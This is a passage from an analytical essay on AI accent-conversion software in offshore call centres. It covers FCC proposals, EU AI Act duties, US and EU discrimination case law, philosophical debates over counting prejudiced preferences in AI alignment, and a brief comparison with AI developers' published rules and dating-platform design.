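Transfers would also be expensive. The FCC puts the average customer service salary at $2,904 a year in India and, using official US data, $46,372 in the United States, about 16 times as much. Suppose 7 of every 100 customers who reach India ask for a transfer at the start, and all calls last equally long. If an Indian worker's time costs 1 unit per call, the wage cost of serving those 100 customers rises from 100 units to 93 + 7 × 16 = 205. Customers could also ask for a transfer after hearing the worker speak, so the rule would give companies a new reason to convert workers' accents, even though they would have to reveal where the workers are.

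Workers abroad would also have to be proficient in "American Standard English", which the FCC defines as the formal English of business and academia. The FCC notes that the reading and writing section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, tests this kind of English. That section does not test pronunciation, which suggests that a strong accent would be no obstacle. But the FCC also lists "regional pronunciations" among the things that make workers hard to understand, and it has not chosen a test. A test that marks pronunciation against an American standard could fail workers whom customers understand well.

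The FCC also asks whether companies should report complaints and transfer rates for individual workers as information related to their English. These would be poor measures of a worker's English, because a customer might ask for an American as soon as she hears the word "India." Her request would count against the worker's English even though she had learned nothing about it.

The proposed rules do not mention accent-changing software. In discussing robocalls, the FCC states that it is not seeking comment on regulating AI specifically, but it does ask how AI might feature in alternatives to its proposals. A vendor could suggest accent conversion as one such alternative. Under the proposed rules, a company could tell a customer that the worker is in Manila without telling her that software is changing his accent, so she would mistake the converted accent for his own.

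The rules were still a proposal when trade groups filed objections in June 2026. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Reply Comments on Onshoring FCC*, argued that the FCC lacks the legal authority and that the opening comments overwhelmingly opposed the plan. Those comments reflect the views of those who filed them, and customers may disagree. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) said competition already pushes companies to provide good service. The Cloud Communications Alliance (2026), which filed jointly with another industry group, warned of higher costs and limited security benefits. These objections mostly concern the limits on foreign call centres. A rule that only required companies to answer truthfully when customers ask where a worker is would cost much less.

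### Laws on disclosing AI

The Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 is a bipartisan bill in the US Congress. The FCC says it would require businesses to make sure workers disclose their location at the start of each customer service call, and transfer customers to the United States if they ask. Companies that move call centres abroad would find it harder to get federal grants and guaranteed loans. The bill was not law when the FCC described it in March 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

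The bill would also require companies to tell customers when they are communicating with AI, and to transfer them to a human in the United States on request. These requirements probably would not apply to a worker using accent conversion, because he is human, but they would apply to calls run by Supervised AI.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets transparency duties that start on 2 August 2026. The Act can apply to companies outside the EU if people in the EU receive the system's output, so it could cover a call from Hyderabad to Hamburg. One duty is to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. An accent converter only carries a conversation between two people, so this duty probably does not apply to it.

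Companies that provide systems for generating synthetic audio must also mark the output, in machine-readable form, as artificially generated or manipulated. Accent converters resynthesise the worker's speech, so the duty seems to apply to their vendors. But the Act exempts systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. A vendor could argue that the worker's words and meaning stay the same. A critic could reply that the accent is a substantial part of the recording, and that changing it is what the vendor charges for. Even if the critic is right, the mark is meant for detection software, so customers would not hear it.

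Article 50 also requires companies that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, among other things, and would falsely appear authentic. Under a literal reading, this definition could cover a converted voice that still sounds like the worker, because he is a real person and the customer would think he naturally speaks that way. A preset voice that resembles no real person might fall outside the rule, although it alters his voice more. A court might avoid this odd result by deciding that the worker's own words, spoken live and with his consent, are authentic whatever accent the customer hears.

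## How discrimination law treats customer preferences

An employer that tells customers about accent conversion may still be breaking the law by requiring workers to use it. In the United States, the main law on this is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate in hiring, pay or working conditions because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Employers accused of discrimination have often replied that they have nothing against the worker and are only giving customers what they want. Federal appeals courts have rejected this defence since 1971.

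### Customer preference as a defence

Celio Diaz applied to Pan American World Airways in 1967 for a cabin attendant job, which the airline gave only to women. Title VII lets an employer require a particular sex, religion or national origin if this is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning one reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. The trial court thought Pan Am met this test. Passengers overwhelmingly preferred women, and the court accepted a psychiatrist's testimony that women were better at meeting passengers' psychological needs.

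In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), the Fifth Circuit reversed a ruling that had allowed Pan Am to hire only women as flight attendants. The judges accepted that passengers preferred women, but said that an airline's main function is to carry people safely and noted that Pan Am already had 283 male stewards on its foreign flights. They considered a soothing manner useful but "tangential" to that function. Pan Am could consider it when assessing each applicant, but could not exclude all men just because most of them might be worse at soothing passengers.

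The judges reasoned that Congress had passed the Act largely to overcome prejudices like those of the passengers, so it made no sense to let the same prejudices excuse discrimination. A customer preference can justify discrimination only if the company could not perform its primary service without satisfying it. On a support call, that service is solving a problem by talking, so the customer has to understand the worker but does not have to like his accent.

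Some employers argue that they will lose business altogether. Delia Fernandez, an administrative assistant at a Californian oil-products company, wanted to become its director of international operations. A former vice-president testified that Latin American clients would react badly to a woman, and the trial court concluded that the job required a man. In *Fernandez v. Wynn Oil Co* (1981), the Ninth Circuit rejected that conclusion, but Fernandez still lost because the judges agreed that she was unqualified. The evidence they counted against her included testimony that she was not proficient in English and had difficulty with articulation.

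Employers may also say that giving in to customers protects the worker. Brenda Chaney, a black certified nursing assistant (CNA) in Indiana, received a daily assignment sheet with a note that one resident "Prefers No Black CNAs". Chaney said she once found this resident on the floor, too weak to stand, and had to search the building for a white colleague to help. The nursing home argued that residents had a right to choose their carers and that ignoring their wishes would expose black staff to racial abuse.

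In *Chaney v. Plainfield Healthcare Center* (2010), the Seventh Circuit held that a nursing home created a racially hostile workplace by honouring residents' preferences about their carers' race. Courts sometimes let patients choose a carer of their own sex, because many people mind undressing in front of the opposite sex, but the judges found no similar privacy interest in a carer's race. They said the home could have dealt with abuse better by warning residents before admitting them, trying to change their behaviour, or telling all employees that they could ask for protection from a resident who harassed them.

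If employees can ask for protection, the choice is theirs. An employer that offers accent conversion to anyone tired of insults gives workers a similar choice, but one that switches it on for every Indian worker, supposedly for their own good, acts more like the nursing home.

The case closest to call-centre work concerned an Alabama telemarketing company that urged people to vote in the 1994 elections. When political clients asked, the company had black workers call black voters and white workers call white voters, with different scripts and in separate rooms. The theory was that voters would sympathise with voices like their own, according to the Northern District of Alabama's *Ferrill v. Parker Group, Inc* (1997). Shirley Ferrill, one of the black callers, won $500 in compensation. On appeal, the Eleventh Circuit's *Ferrill v. The Parker Group Inc* (1999) confirmed that the company was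 liable for assigning work by race even though it felt no hostility towards black people.

The company also matched callers with Midwestern accents to Midwestern voters, but the judges did not rule on that. They did point out that employers can never use the occupational-qualification defence for race, but can use it in very narrow circumstances for national origin. This could matter for accent conversion, because workers who sue over their accents usually claim national-origin discrimination.

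### European rulings

European Union law leads to a similar result. In *Feryn* (2008), a director of a Belgian company that fitted garage doors had said publicly that it would not hire Moroccans because customers did not want them in their homes. The EU Court of Justice ruled that such a statement was direct discrimination, even though no rejected applicant had come forward. Miguel Poiares Maduro, the advocate general who advised the court, thought the customers' attitude was irrelevant. He argued that if the director was right about them, this only showed that the market would not cure discrimination.

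In *Bougnaoui* (2017), a French IT consultancy dismissed Asma Bougnaoui, a design engineer, after a client objected to her headscarf and she refused to stop wearing it on client visits. The court held that a genuine occupational requirement has to come from the nature of the work or its setting, so an employer's willingness to satisfy a customer is not enough.

In *Achbita* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company could sometimes ban all visible religious, political and philosophical signs, because it may legitimately want to appear neutral to customers. An employer that used accent conversion on all its phone lines might cite this ruling. But the comparison is weak, because an employee can work without wearing a religious sign, while a worker whose accent has been made "neutral" still has an accent.

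### When an accent interferes with the job

Unlike race, an accent can directly affect how well someone does a job that involves talking. Manuel Fragante moved to Hawaii from the Philippines in 1981 and applied to be a clerk for the City and County of Honolulu. According to Quimbee's *Fragante v. City & County of Honolulu*, he got the highest score on the written test, but the job involved giving information to 200 to 300 people a day, and two interviewers noted that his heavy accent made him hard to understand.

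The appeals court ruled against Fragante in 1989, in an opinion by Judge Trott. It held that an employer may act on an accent only if the accent materially interferes with job performance. It also told courts to look very closely at such claims, because an employer can easily use accent as a cover for discrimination by national origin. The judges still accepted Honolulu's explanation that it had rejected Fragante because the public would have trouble understanding him.

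The legal scholar Mari Matsuda criticised this result in her 1991 Yale Law Journal article *Voices of America*. She argued that courts state a demanding rule and then largely take the employer's word that the rule has been met. Honolulu's interviewers had no training in assessing speech and no standard way of doing so. A linguist testified that Fragante spoke standard English with a Filipino accent, and that listeners who were not prejudiced against that accent would understand him.

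Matsuda proposed that courts ask what level of communication the job needs, whether the employer assessed the person's speech fairly, whether relevant, unprejudiced listeners can understand it, and what help the employer could reasonably provide. An employer could reply that it has to serve prejudiced customers too, and that a clerk they can't understand will hold up the queue whatever the reason. This is a practical problem, since the students in Gainesville caught fewer words of Indian English when they saw a South Asian face. But if employers could use such failures as a defence, the most prejudiced customers would have the most say in who gets hired.

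### Guidance from the employment regulator

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, turned the rule into a two-part test in its 2016 guidance. According to JD Supra, the employer must show that the job requires effective spoken English and that the person's accent materially interferes with their ability to communicate in English. A strong accent alone does not meet the test, which follows the distinction between intelligibility and accentedness.

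According to the Open Legal Blog Archive (2017), suitable evidence includes documented mistakes caused by difficulty understanding the person, assessments from several credible people who know both the person and the job, and specific poor work linked to speech. A record of customers writing down the wrong amount would therefore help an employer much more than a low satisfaction score.

The law firm Winston & Strawn describes two examples from the guidance. An accent might legitimately count against someone who has to communicate quickly with upset passengers at an airport. But an experienced shop worker who is easy to understand may have a good claim if the employer tells them to "try to speak more like an American". The firm adds that courts have generally ruled against employers when there was evidence that the worker spoke English well or did the job satisfactorily. If the firm is right,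 courts may defer to employers less than Matsuda found they did in 1991.

The guidance also covers companies that supply workers to other companies. In an example the American Staffing Association describes, a client wants applicants with no accent, and the staffing firm cannot use the client's preference as a justification. If both companies have the right to control the worker's employment, both may be liable as joint employers. A client firm that demands accent conversion from an outsourcing company in Ohio could face the same risk.

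The EEOC updated its national-origin page in November 2025, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. On that page, the EEOC warns that offensive remarks about an accent can be illegal harassment if they are frequent or severe enough, and that the harasser can be a customer. The EEOC also says that customer preference does not justify hiring foreign workers over American ones. Law360's *What To Know As EEOC Drills Down On Anti-American Bias* describes the agency's current focus on such hiring cases as a major break with its past approach.

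### Three ways to classify accent conversion

No court appears to have ruled on whether an employer may require accent conversion. The answer would probably depend on which workers have to use it and why.

A worker could argue that the employer has imposed a working condition on him because of his national origin. The argument is strongest if a company in Ohio requires the software for employees from India but not for those from Scotland, without testing whether customers understand either group. Under *Diaz*, the company could not justify the requirement by saying that customers prefer American voices, and *Ferrill* suggests that the worker would not have to prove hostility. He might not have to show that he lost pay either. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a worker challenging a transfer must show some harm to the conditions of employment, but the harm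 need not be significant.

The employer's best reply is that the software is a neutral tool, like a headset, that everyone on the phones uses. But it would hardly change the voice of an employee from Ohio, who already has roughly the target accent, while her Indian colleague would sound like someone else. Under US law, this is disparate impact, meaning that a rule applies to everyone but burdens one group more. The employer would have to show that the rule is job-related and necessary for the business. Proof that customers mishear amounts less often would support that case, but higher ratings alone should not.

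Disparate-impact claims now get less support from the federal government. The EEOC moved away from them in June 2026, and five days later the Justice Department declared the agency's guidelines on them unconstitutional, according to Ogletree Deakins' *Workplace Language Rules and the EEOC's Renewed Focus on Anti-American National Origin Discrimination*. Fourteen states have said they will keep enforcing their civil rights laws on the basis of disparate impact. Workers can also still bring these claims themselves under Title VII.

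A third view treats accent conversion as a reasonable adjustment, like a screen reader for a blind employee. This argument works best for an applicant who would otherwise be turned down because customers really do misunderstand him. US employers have no duty to make adjustments for national origin (LexBlog, 2016), so he could not demand the software. But an employer that already owns it would find it harder to argue that his accent prevents him from doing the job. The argument does not support requiring all workers to use the software.

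Under existing law, an American employer is therefore fairly safe if it tests each worker's intelligibility, offers the software to those whom customers often mishear, and lets any other worker who wants the software use it. The legal risk rises if the employer chooses users by nationality or relies on customers' complaints about accents.

### Workers outside American law

Most of the people whose accents the software changes could not use these rules. Title VII does not cover foreign nationals working outside the United States. *Citing Title VII's Territorial Limitations, Court Dismisses Middle Eastern Woman's Sexual Harassment Case* (Pospis Law, 2017) reports that a New York court dismissed a claim because of this limit. The law under which Ferrill sued protects only people within US jurisdiction.

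Until 1991, Title VII did not protect Americans working abroad either. That year the Supreme Court ruled against Ali Boureslan, a US citizen who had worked for an American oil company in Saudi Arabia. Courts presume that American statutes apply only within the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise, according to FindLaw's summary of the decision. Congress responded the same year by extending Title VII to US citizens working abroad for American employers or for foreign companies that American employers control, according to GGI, an international network of professional firms.

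Two people at neighbouring desks in Manila can therefore have different rights. If an American outsourcing company made both use accent conversion because of where their families came from, a Filipino-American with US citizenship could sue under Title VII, but her Filipino colleague could not. If their employer were French-owned, like Teleperformance, Title VII would normally cover neither.

Indian law offers workers little protection against discrimination by private employers. The constitution forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, religion, caste, sex and place of birth, but these guarantees mainly bind the state. India has no general law covering private employers, only narrower ones on subjects such as disability and equal pay for women. Even a general law might not help much, because if everyone in a Hyderabad call centre is Indian and has to use the accent software, a worker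 cannot point to a colleague of another nationality whom the employer treats better.

The Philippine Labor Code commits the state to equal work opportunities regardless of sex, race or creed, but does not mention accent. A Filipino worker may get more help from the rules on dismissal. An employer can dismiss someone for disobedience only if the order was lawful, reasonable and connected with the job. A worker who was dismissed for refusing to use accent-changing software could argue that the order was unreasonable because customers already understood him. His employer would answer that Philippine courts give companies wide freedom to decide how staff work.

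## Prejudiced preferences as an alignment target

Most workers whose accents the software changes have little legal protection from customers' prejudices, so their treatment depends heavily on what the software's makers choose to build. The makers' simplest option is to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible, giving each person's preferences equal weight. An engineer can come close to this unintentionally by tuning the software to raise satisfaction scores.

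### Counting every preference equally

This target comes from preference utilitarianism, the view that the best policy satisfies people's preferences most fully overall, weighted by their strength. The view seems fair. If a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre and more people want the pool, the town builds the pool without having to show that swimmers are better people than theatregoers.

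But the same arithmetic counts satisfying a customer's prejudice as a benefit. Suppose that losing his accent at work for a month bothers a worker 200 times as much as hearing a converted voice pleases one prejudiced customer. If he takes 40 calls a day, half of them from such customers, then after ten days their total pleasure outweighs his discomfort for the whole month.

Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses a harsher case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority is upset merely by knowing that a small minority lives nearby. If the majority is large enough, the utilitarian calculation favours removing the minority. The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that such cases are fantasies because real majorities don't care enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang answers that even weak feelings can outweigh it if enough people have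 them. Call centres easily meet this condition, since a worker who takes 40 calls a day speaks to nearly 10,000 customers a year.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two legal scholars who favour counting every preference, suggest that going against people's prejudices may change them and so raise welfare in the long run. Chang finds it implausible that the case against persecution should depend on whether the persecutors can change. The possibility of change would also be a weak safeguard for accent conversion, because customers' attitudes to accents seem to change slowly.

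### Harsanyi's exclusion of malice

The economist John Harsanyi kept the utilitarian method of adding up preferences but changed which preferences count. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), he first replaces people's "manifest" preferences, which they reveal by what they do, with their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. He then excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they remain after this reflection.

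Correcting customers' mistaken beliefs could remove much of the prejudice from support calls. A customer may want an American because she believes that workers in India can't approve refunds. If she learned that they can, she might not mind who answered. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi describes someone who had a bad teacher and years later resents a stranger with a similar accent. He says this "obviously makes no sense" and attributes it to stimulus generalisation, in which a learned reaction spreads to things that resemble the original. A customer who once spent an hour with an unhelpful worker may likewise resent the next worker with a similar accent.

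Harsanyi excludes malice because he thinks our duties to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy. Goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help her hurt another out of spite. He excludes only the hostile part of a malicious person's personality, so a customer who despises Indians is still entitled to a correct bill and an explanation she can follow.

But many prejudiced customers don't wish anyone harm. A customer may rate a worker lower because an Indian accent irritates them. Harsanyi admits in a footnote that utilitarians have no clear way to tell legitimate interests from illegitimate ones, and that finding one would be a major advance. By 1992 he wanted to exclude the much broader category that Ronald Dworkin had named external preferences.

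### Dworkin's external preferences

Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, set out the idea in a 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books about two rejected law school applicants. In the 1940s the University of Texas rejected Sweatt, a black applicant, because state law reserved the school for white students. In 1970 the University of Washington rejected DeFunis, a Jewish applicant whose grades and test scores would have got him in if he had belonged to certain other minorities. Dworkin wanted to explain why Texas had wronged Sweatt if Washington had not wronged DeFunis.

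He imagined unprejudiced officials in Texas defending the colour bar. They could say that commercial law firms would lose their clients if they hired black lawyers, or that former students would stop giving money. An employer that converts accents to please its customers can make the same argument.

Dworkin replies by separating personal preferences from external ones, and he would count only the personal ones. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, such as getting a charge removed. An external preference is about what other people should get, such as wanting call-centre jobs to go to Americans. Counting everyone's preferences is attractive because it treats people as equals, but it stops doing so if a person's chance of getting what he wants depends on how much others respect him. In Dworkin's example, healthy racists want scarce medicine to go to a white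 patient instead of a black patient who needs it more. If officials count that preference, the black patient loses out because of what other people think of him.

Dworkin's objection also applies when an argument relies on prejudice indirectly. A government might defend segregated factories by saying that they produce more, but if they produce more only because workers are prejudiced, the argument still relies on that prejudice. An employer that defends accent conversion because it raises customer ratings would be relying on prejudice in the same way, to the extent that conversion raises ratings by hiding an accent that customers look down on. The test is whether the disadvantage a policy imposes would be justified if the prejudice did not exist. An employer that offers conversion to workers whom customers often mishear could pass this test even if most of those workers are Indian.

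Dworkin's critics objected to his claim that counting external preferences counts some people twice. H. L. A. Hart suggested that leaving them out would instead undercount the people who hold them. Chang agrees that "double counting" assumes what Dworkin needed to prove, and reports that Dworkin later called the phrase a summary of his argument. In the fuller argument, Dworkin held that anyone committed to counting people equally has a reason to reject a Nazi's wish that Jewish people's preferences count for less. Chang thinks a utilitarian could count that wish without contradicting himself, but would then be acting partly as a pollster, carrying out theories because they are popular even though he believes they are false.

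Another problem is that Dworkin's rule excludes generous wishes as well as hostile ones. It would exclude a customer's wish that workers be free to keep their own accents, because that is also an external preference. Some philosophers would exclude only preferences that deny people's equal worth. This suits accent conversion better, but someone has to decide which preferences those are.

Michael Winger, a New York lawyer, argued in a letter responding to the essay that such difficulties are a reason to hold on to plainer principles, for example that all racial discrimination is wrong. Engineers have a similar reason to want plain rules, because a company can easily check whether it has turned the software on for every worker from India but can't check the motive behind each customer's rating.

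### Comfort or contempt

A customer who asks for a familiar voice may be thinking only of her own comfort. She may find an American accent restful and have no view about who should work in call centres. That looks like a personal preference, which Dworkin would count.

Dworkin discusses a similar case, a white student who wants white classmates. The wish is about who the student himself studies with, but Dworkin calls it "parasitic" on external preferences if it comes from contempt for black people, and he would not let it justify segregation. The way someone phrases a wish does not settle whether it is personal or external. As Chang notes, with a loose enough definition of a "good", any external preference can be restated as a personal one, so that "Indians should not have these jobs" becomes "I enjoy calls more when no Indian answers."

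Researchers can learn more about why customers want a different accent by observing when that wish changes. Customers who stop minding an Indian accent after two easy minutes probably wanted a conversation that took less effort, while those who turn against a converted voice when they learn that the speaker is in Hyderabad were not reacting to the sound. Researchers could test this on groups of customers, but software could not reliably identify one customer's motive during a call.

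Even if customers want a worker's accent changed only for innocent comfort, the mild pleasure of 10,000 customers could outweigh the worker's strong objection. According to Crooked Timber's *Other-regarding preferences* (2003), John Stuart Mill argued that everyone is better off if society marks out an area in which individuals decide for themselves, even when imposing conformity would satisfy more preferences in the short term. If that area includes how a person speaks, the worker's choice stands however many customers object, and nobody has to investigate customers' motives or filter out their prejudiced preferences.

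It is hard to decide where the private area ends. Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, objects that almost every action affects somebody else. If we define the private area as whatever we have a right to do, we can't use it to explain why we have those rights. A worker's voice is his own, but the customer has to understand it to get her bill corrected. His right to decide how he sounds would therefore need an exception for calls where she can't understand him, or his employer would have to find another way to help her.

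### Filtering preferences or filtering outcomes

Goodin (1986), in *Laundering preferences*, distinguishes two ways of stopping nasty preferences from deciding policy. An output filter blocks certain results whatever people want, which is how most rights work. An input filter excludes certain preferences before anyone adds them up. Engineers using an output filter could train the software on raw satisfaction scores but prevent employers from turning it on against a worker's will. With an input filter, they would remove the effect of prejudice from the scores before training.

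Goodin prefers input filters because he thinks a society disrespects people when it gives weight to others' wish to degrade them, even if a right then prevents the degradation. He also tries to justify filtering people's preferences by appealing to other things those people want, rather than imposing an outsider's values.

Some choices rest on ignorance and don't reflect what the person wants. People may also agree to stop meddling with others if others stop meddling with them. A customer with a strong Glasgow accent might give up her say over the worker's accent in exchange for nobody altering hers. And some people have preferences about their own preferences. A customer might feel a flash of dislike when she hears an Indian accent and wish she didn't. Ignoring that dislike follows her considered wish.

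Goodin also argues that a sadist enjoys humiliating a person more than kicking a dog only because society recognises a person's greater dignity, so the sadist needs the public respect for others that he attacks. The argument is ingenious, but it has little to do with the customer in Ohio, who doesn't want to humiliate anyone. Goodin's last argument is Harsanyi's, that concern for others can't require us to help someone be cruel.

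Most of these arguments do not apply to a customer who is unashamed of her prejudice, has her facts right and wants no bargain with anyone. Goodin concedes that "principled malevolence" can survive when people censor themselves, and that policymakers have to deal with it. He accepts that this is a form of paternalism, but defends it partly on the grounds that officials would only be ignoring a demand, not forcing anyone to do anything, and that voters can remove them afterwards. Customers and workers can't vote out a software vendor, and may not know that it filters anything.

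Legislatures already restrict what members may say about each other in debate, and Goodin proposes extending the restriction to insults against groups of citizens. Members could still vote for a racist bill, but the legislature would not officially accept racist reasons for it. Goodin admits that this may be little more than a polite fiction, but he thinks such gestures matter to people's dignity.

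A client firm could do something similar by dropping "accent" from its list of complaints and keeping "could not understand the amount". This would change which complaints managers act on. Some customers would learn to say they could not understand, so the firm would need to check a sample of recordings.

### Preferences with an unjust history

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, pays more attention to how people came to want what they want. *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?* summarises his view that governments should sometimes override the private preferences people show as consumers. He says they should do so when those preferences conflict with collective judgements, such as aspirations for social justice, when people have adapted to unjust conditions or undue limits, or when their choices harm their own welfare over a lifetime.

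He argues that laws, habits and the available options help form preferences, so a government that simply satisfies them is not neutral. For example, companies that trained foreign workers to sound American may have helped form the taste they now cite as a reason for accent conversion.

Sunstein's distinction between consumers and citizens also matters for how a company should find out what customers want. A customer might rate an Indian worker lower after a call and still support a law against accent discrimination. Similarly, Goodin reports that Thai villagers voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because discussion had brought out their concern for the community. A company might get a different answer by asking a panel of customers to discuss and write a rule for using accent conversion than by averaging their ratings.

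One objection to the rule is that most preferences have some injustice in their history. The rule could also count against a worker whose wish to hide his accent is an adaptive preference, formed in response to abuse. It could take away his protection without stopping the abuse.

### The case against filtering

Unlike a philosopher, a vendor that leaves a preference out of a calculation uses power over strangers. Few people would choose a Californian software company to decide which wishes of customers in Ohio and workers in Hyderabad deserve respect. Voters can replace a legislature that gets this wrong, and a higher court can overrule a judge, but a customer whose complaint the vendor filters out has no one to appeal to.

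Filters can also hide the designer's own bias. Suppose an engineer training a program to remove prejudiced complaints decides that most complaints about Indian accents are prejudiced. The program may then discard a complaint from a retired man with hearing loss who could not make out his new password. An engineer who finds Indian English hard to follow might make the opposite mistake and classify nearly every complaint as a problem of understanding. Either way, managers would see only the filtered score and not the engineer's mistake.

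A company can reduce this danger by relying on transcription tests, which don't require anyone to judge a customer's motives. Somebody still has to decide which customers to test and how many mistakes are too many, but outsiders can check those choices more easily than a program's estimates of customers' prejudice.

Opponents of accent conversion should be troubled most by the objection that a company can exclude customers' prejudice from its decisions without removing it from the calls. If the company refuses to accommodate prejudiced customers, the insults still reach its workers and not the people who chose to exclude those customers' preferences.

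### Complicity and protection

In the 1840s Charlotte, Emily and Anne Brontë published as Currer, Ellis and Acton Bell, partly because they suspected that critics were prejudiced against women writers. The names helped them get the fair reading they wanted, but using them didn't mean the sisters endorsed the prejudice. Their publisher did them a favour by agreeing to print the names. If it had required every woman to use a man's name, the title pages would have looked the same, but the publisher would have been enforcing the critics' prejudice for its own profit.

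Accent conversion protects a worker when he asks for it and can stop using it. An employer that imposes it to please customers is carrying out their prejudice. The two cases can be hard to tell apart, because an employer can pressure workers into choosing the software by letting customers abuse those who decline it. An employer that describes the software as protection should therefore also protect workers who decline it, because otherwise it is relying on the abuse to persuade people to use it.

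One objection is that even a voluntary disguise harms others. Each time a Brontë succeeded as "Mr Bell", it became slightly easier to believe that men wrote the best novels. That harm was real, but it would have been harsh to make the Brontës sacrifice their own prospects to correct the critics. It seems at least as harsh to ask this of a call-centre worker, particularly when his choice probably has little effect on customers' attitudes.

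### From preferences to agreed standards

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, takes up the same problem in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He compares what an AI system could align with, including instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. He concludes that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept, without first settling which morality is true.

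Gabriel considers several ways to find such principles. People might already agree on some, such as basic human rights, or they might vote on them. They might also imagine choosing rules without knowing who they will be, behind what John Rawls called a veil of ignorance. Someone choosing this way could turn out to be the customer, the worker or another speaker of Indian English, so they would have a reason to care about all three.

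The veil of ignorance does not settle how to weigh workers' preferences against customers'. Rawls thought people behind it would want to protect whoever ended up worst off, so they would follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome. Harsanyi called maximin highly irrational and thought people would maximise average welfare. On his view, small gains to enough customers could still outweigh the worker's objection, unless the customers' prejudiced preferences were excluded first.

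In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that preferences are a poor representation of what people value and that adding them up is the wrong aim. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on.

An accent converter's role is close to that of an interpreter. People expect an interpreter to convey what the speaker means clearly enough for the listener to follow, but not to make the speaker sound richer or whiter because the listener would enjoy it. Under this standard, the software can help customers understand the worker without catering to their prejudice, and no one has to measure how strong that prejudice is.

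Negotiated standards have a weakness too, because powerful people tend to write them. Around 2005, the accepted standard in many call centres included a Western name and a neutral accent. The negotiation would have to include workers' own representatives and speakers of Indian English outside the industry, and neither group has had much say so far. People who agreed on a general standard could still disagree about how to apply it. For example, Telus and its critics could both accept that customers should be able to understand workers, but disagree about whether those customers needed the software.

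### Developers' rules for competing parties

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for what their language models should do when people want different things. These rules don't govern accent converters, which follow settings rather than written instructions, but they show how two large developers rank parties whose wishes conflict.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command. The company's rules come first, followed by instructions from developers, who build products on its models, and then instructions from users. By default, the model should treat text from anyone else, such as an email it is summarising, as information and not as instructions.

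Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar but less rigid order: Anthropic, then operators (the businesses that deploy the model), then users. Operators may limit or adjust what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should also not help with illegal discrimination against users, even if an operator instructs it to. It should be honest and considerate towards third parties, such as the other side in a negotiation, but it doesn't represent them or take their orders.

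In accent conversion, the employer resembles the operator, the worker is the user, and the customer is a third party. Under rules like those in Anthropic's constitution, the AI would consider the customer's interest in understanding the call but would not treat her wish for an American accent as an instruction. The employer could choose which accents to offer. It could also prevent the worker from turning the software off if that counts as merely limiting his options, but not if it counts as working against him. The constitution does not settle which it is.

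If an AI system conducts the call, as in Sanas's Supervised AI, the customer becomes the user. She could ask it for an American voice without any worker having to change his. Her motive might be the same, but the people who could object would now be the workers the system replaced and those whose accents she never hears.

### What dating platforms can teach

Dating platforms have long had to deal with prejudiced preferences. *Debiasing Desire* (2018), by Jevan Hutson, Jessie Taft, Solon Barocas and Karen Levy, examines how the design of these platforms affects racial bias. Most of the 25 top-earning American apps they reviewed let users filter potential partners by ethnicity. Hutson and colleagues don't think platforms should tell anyone whom to love, but they argue that platforms already influence people's choices through their categories, search tools and recommendations, and so can't defend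 those features as simply what users want.

They suggest designs that neither obey racial preferences nor forbid them. A platform can remove the race filter, publish rules against racist profiles, or match people on other characteristics. 9Monsters, a Japanese app for gay men, sorts its users into nine types of imaginary monster, which may draw attention away from race. Users can still turn down anyone, but the platform no longer helps them exclude a whole group in advance.

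This paper reviews designs and does not measure whether they reduce bias. The dating site OkCupid offered some evidence in 2014 that people respond to a platform's suggestions. It reported that some pairs its formula rated as poor matches talked to each other more when it told them they were good ones. The experiment did not concern race, and it relied on deceiving people, which makes it an awkward precedent for software that alters voices.

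A call centre could apply the idea openly. It wouldn't let customers request an American, but would send each call to a worker who knows the problem and ask the customer afterwards whether he solved it. A customer who couldn't understand him could still ask for a text message or another worker. The case for resisting prejudice is also stronger here than in dating, because the customer only needs her problem solved, while people are entitled to choose a partner for almost any reason.

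### Three workers and four designs

To compare the different rules with numbers, suppose Anil, Bharat and Chetan work in the same call centre. Customers often mishear Anil, who mildly dislikes accent conversion and would leave it off. They understand Bharat well, but some insult him, and he wants the software. They also understand Chetan well, and he hates having his voice changed.

The table shows how a month of accent conversion would affect everyone's welfare, in points that are comparable between people. Harsanyi thought we should make such comparisons by imagining ourselves in each person's position, with that person's attitudes. An engineer in California may find this easier to do for the customer than for Chetan.

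| Effect of conversion | Anil | Bharat | Chetan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers understand more | +300 | 0 | 0 |
| Prejudiced customers avoid an Indian accent | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Employer gains from shorter calls | +60 | 0 | 0 |
| Employer gains from prejudiced customers' higher ratings | +40 | +40 | +40 |
| Effect on the worker | −30 | +60 | −90 |
| Other speakers lose because customers hear their accent less | −20 | −20 | −20 |
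| Total | +450 | +180 | +30 |

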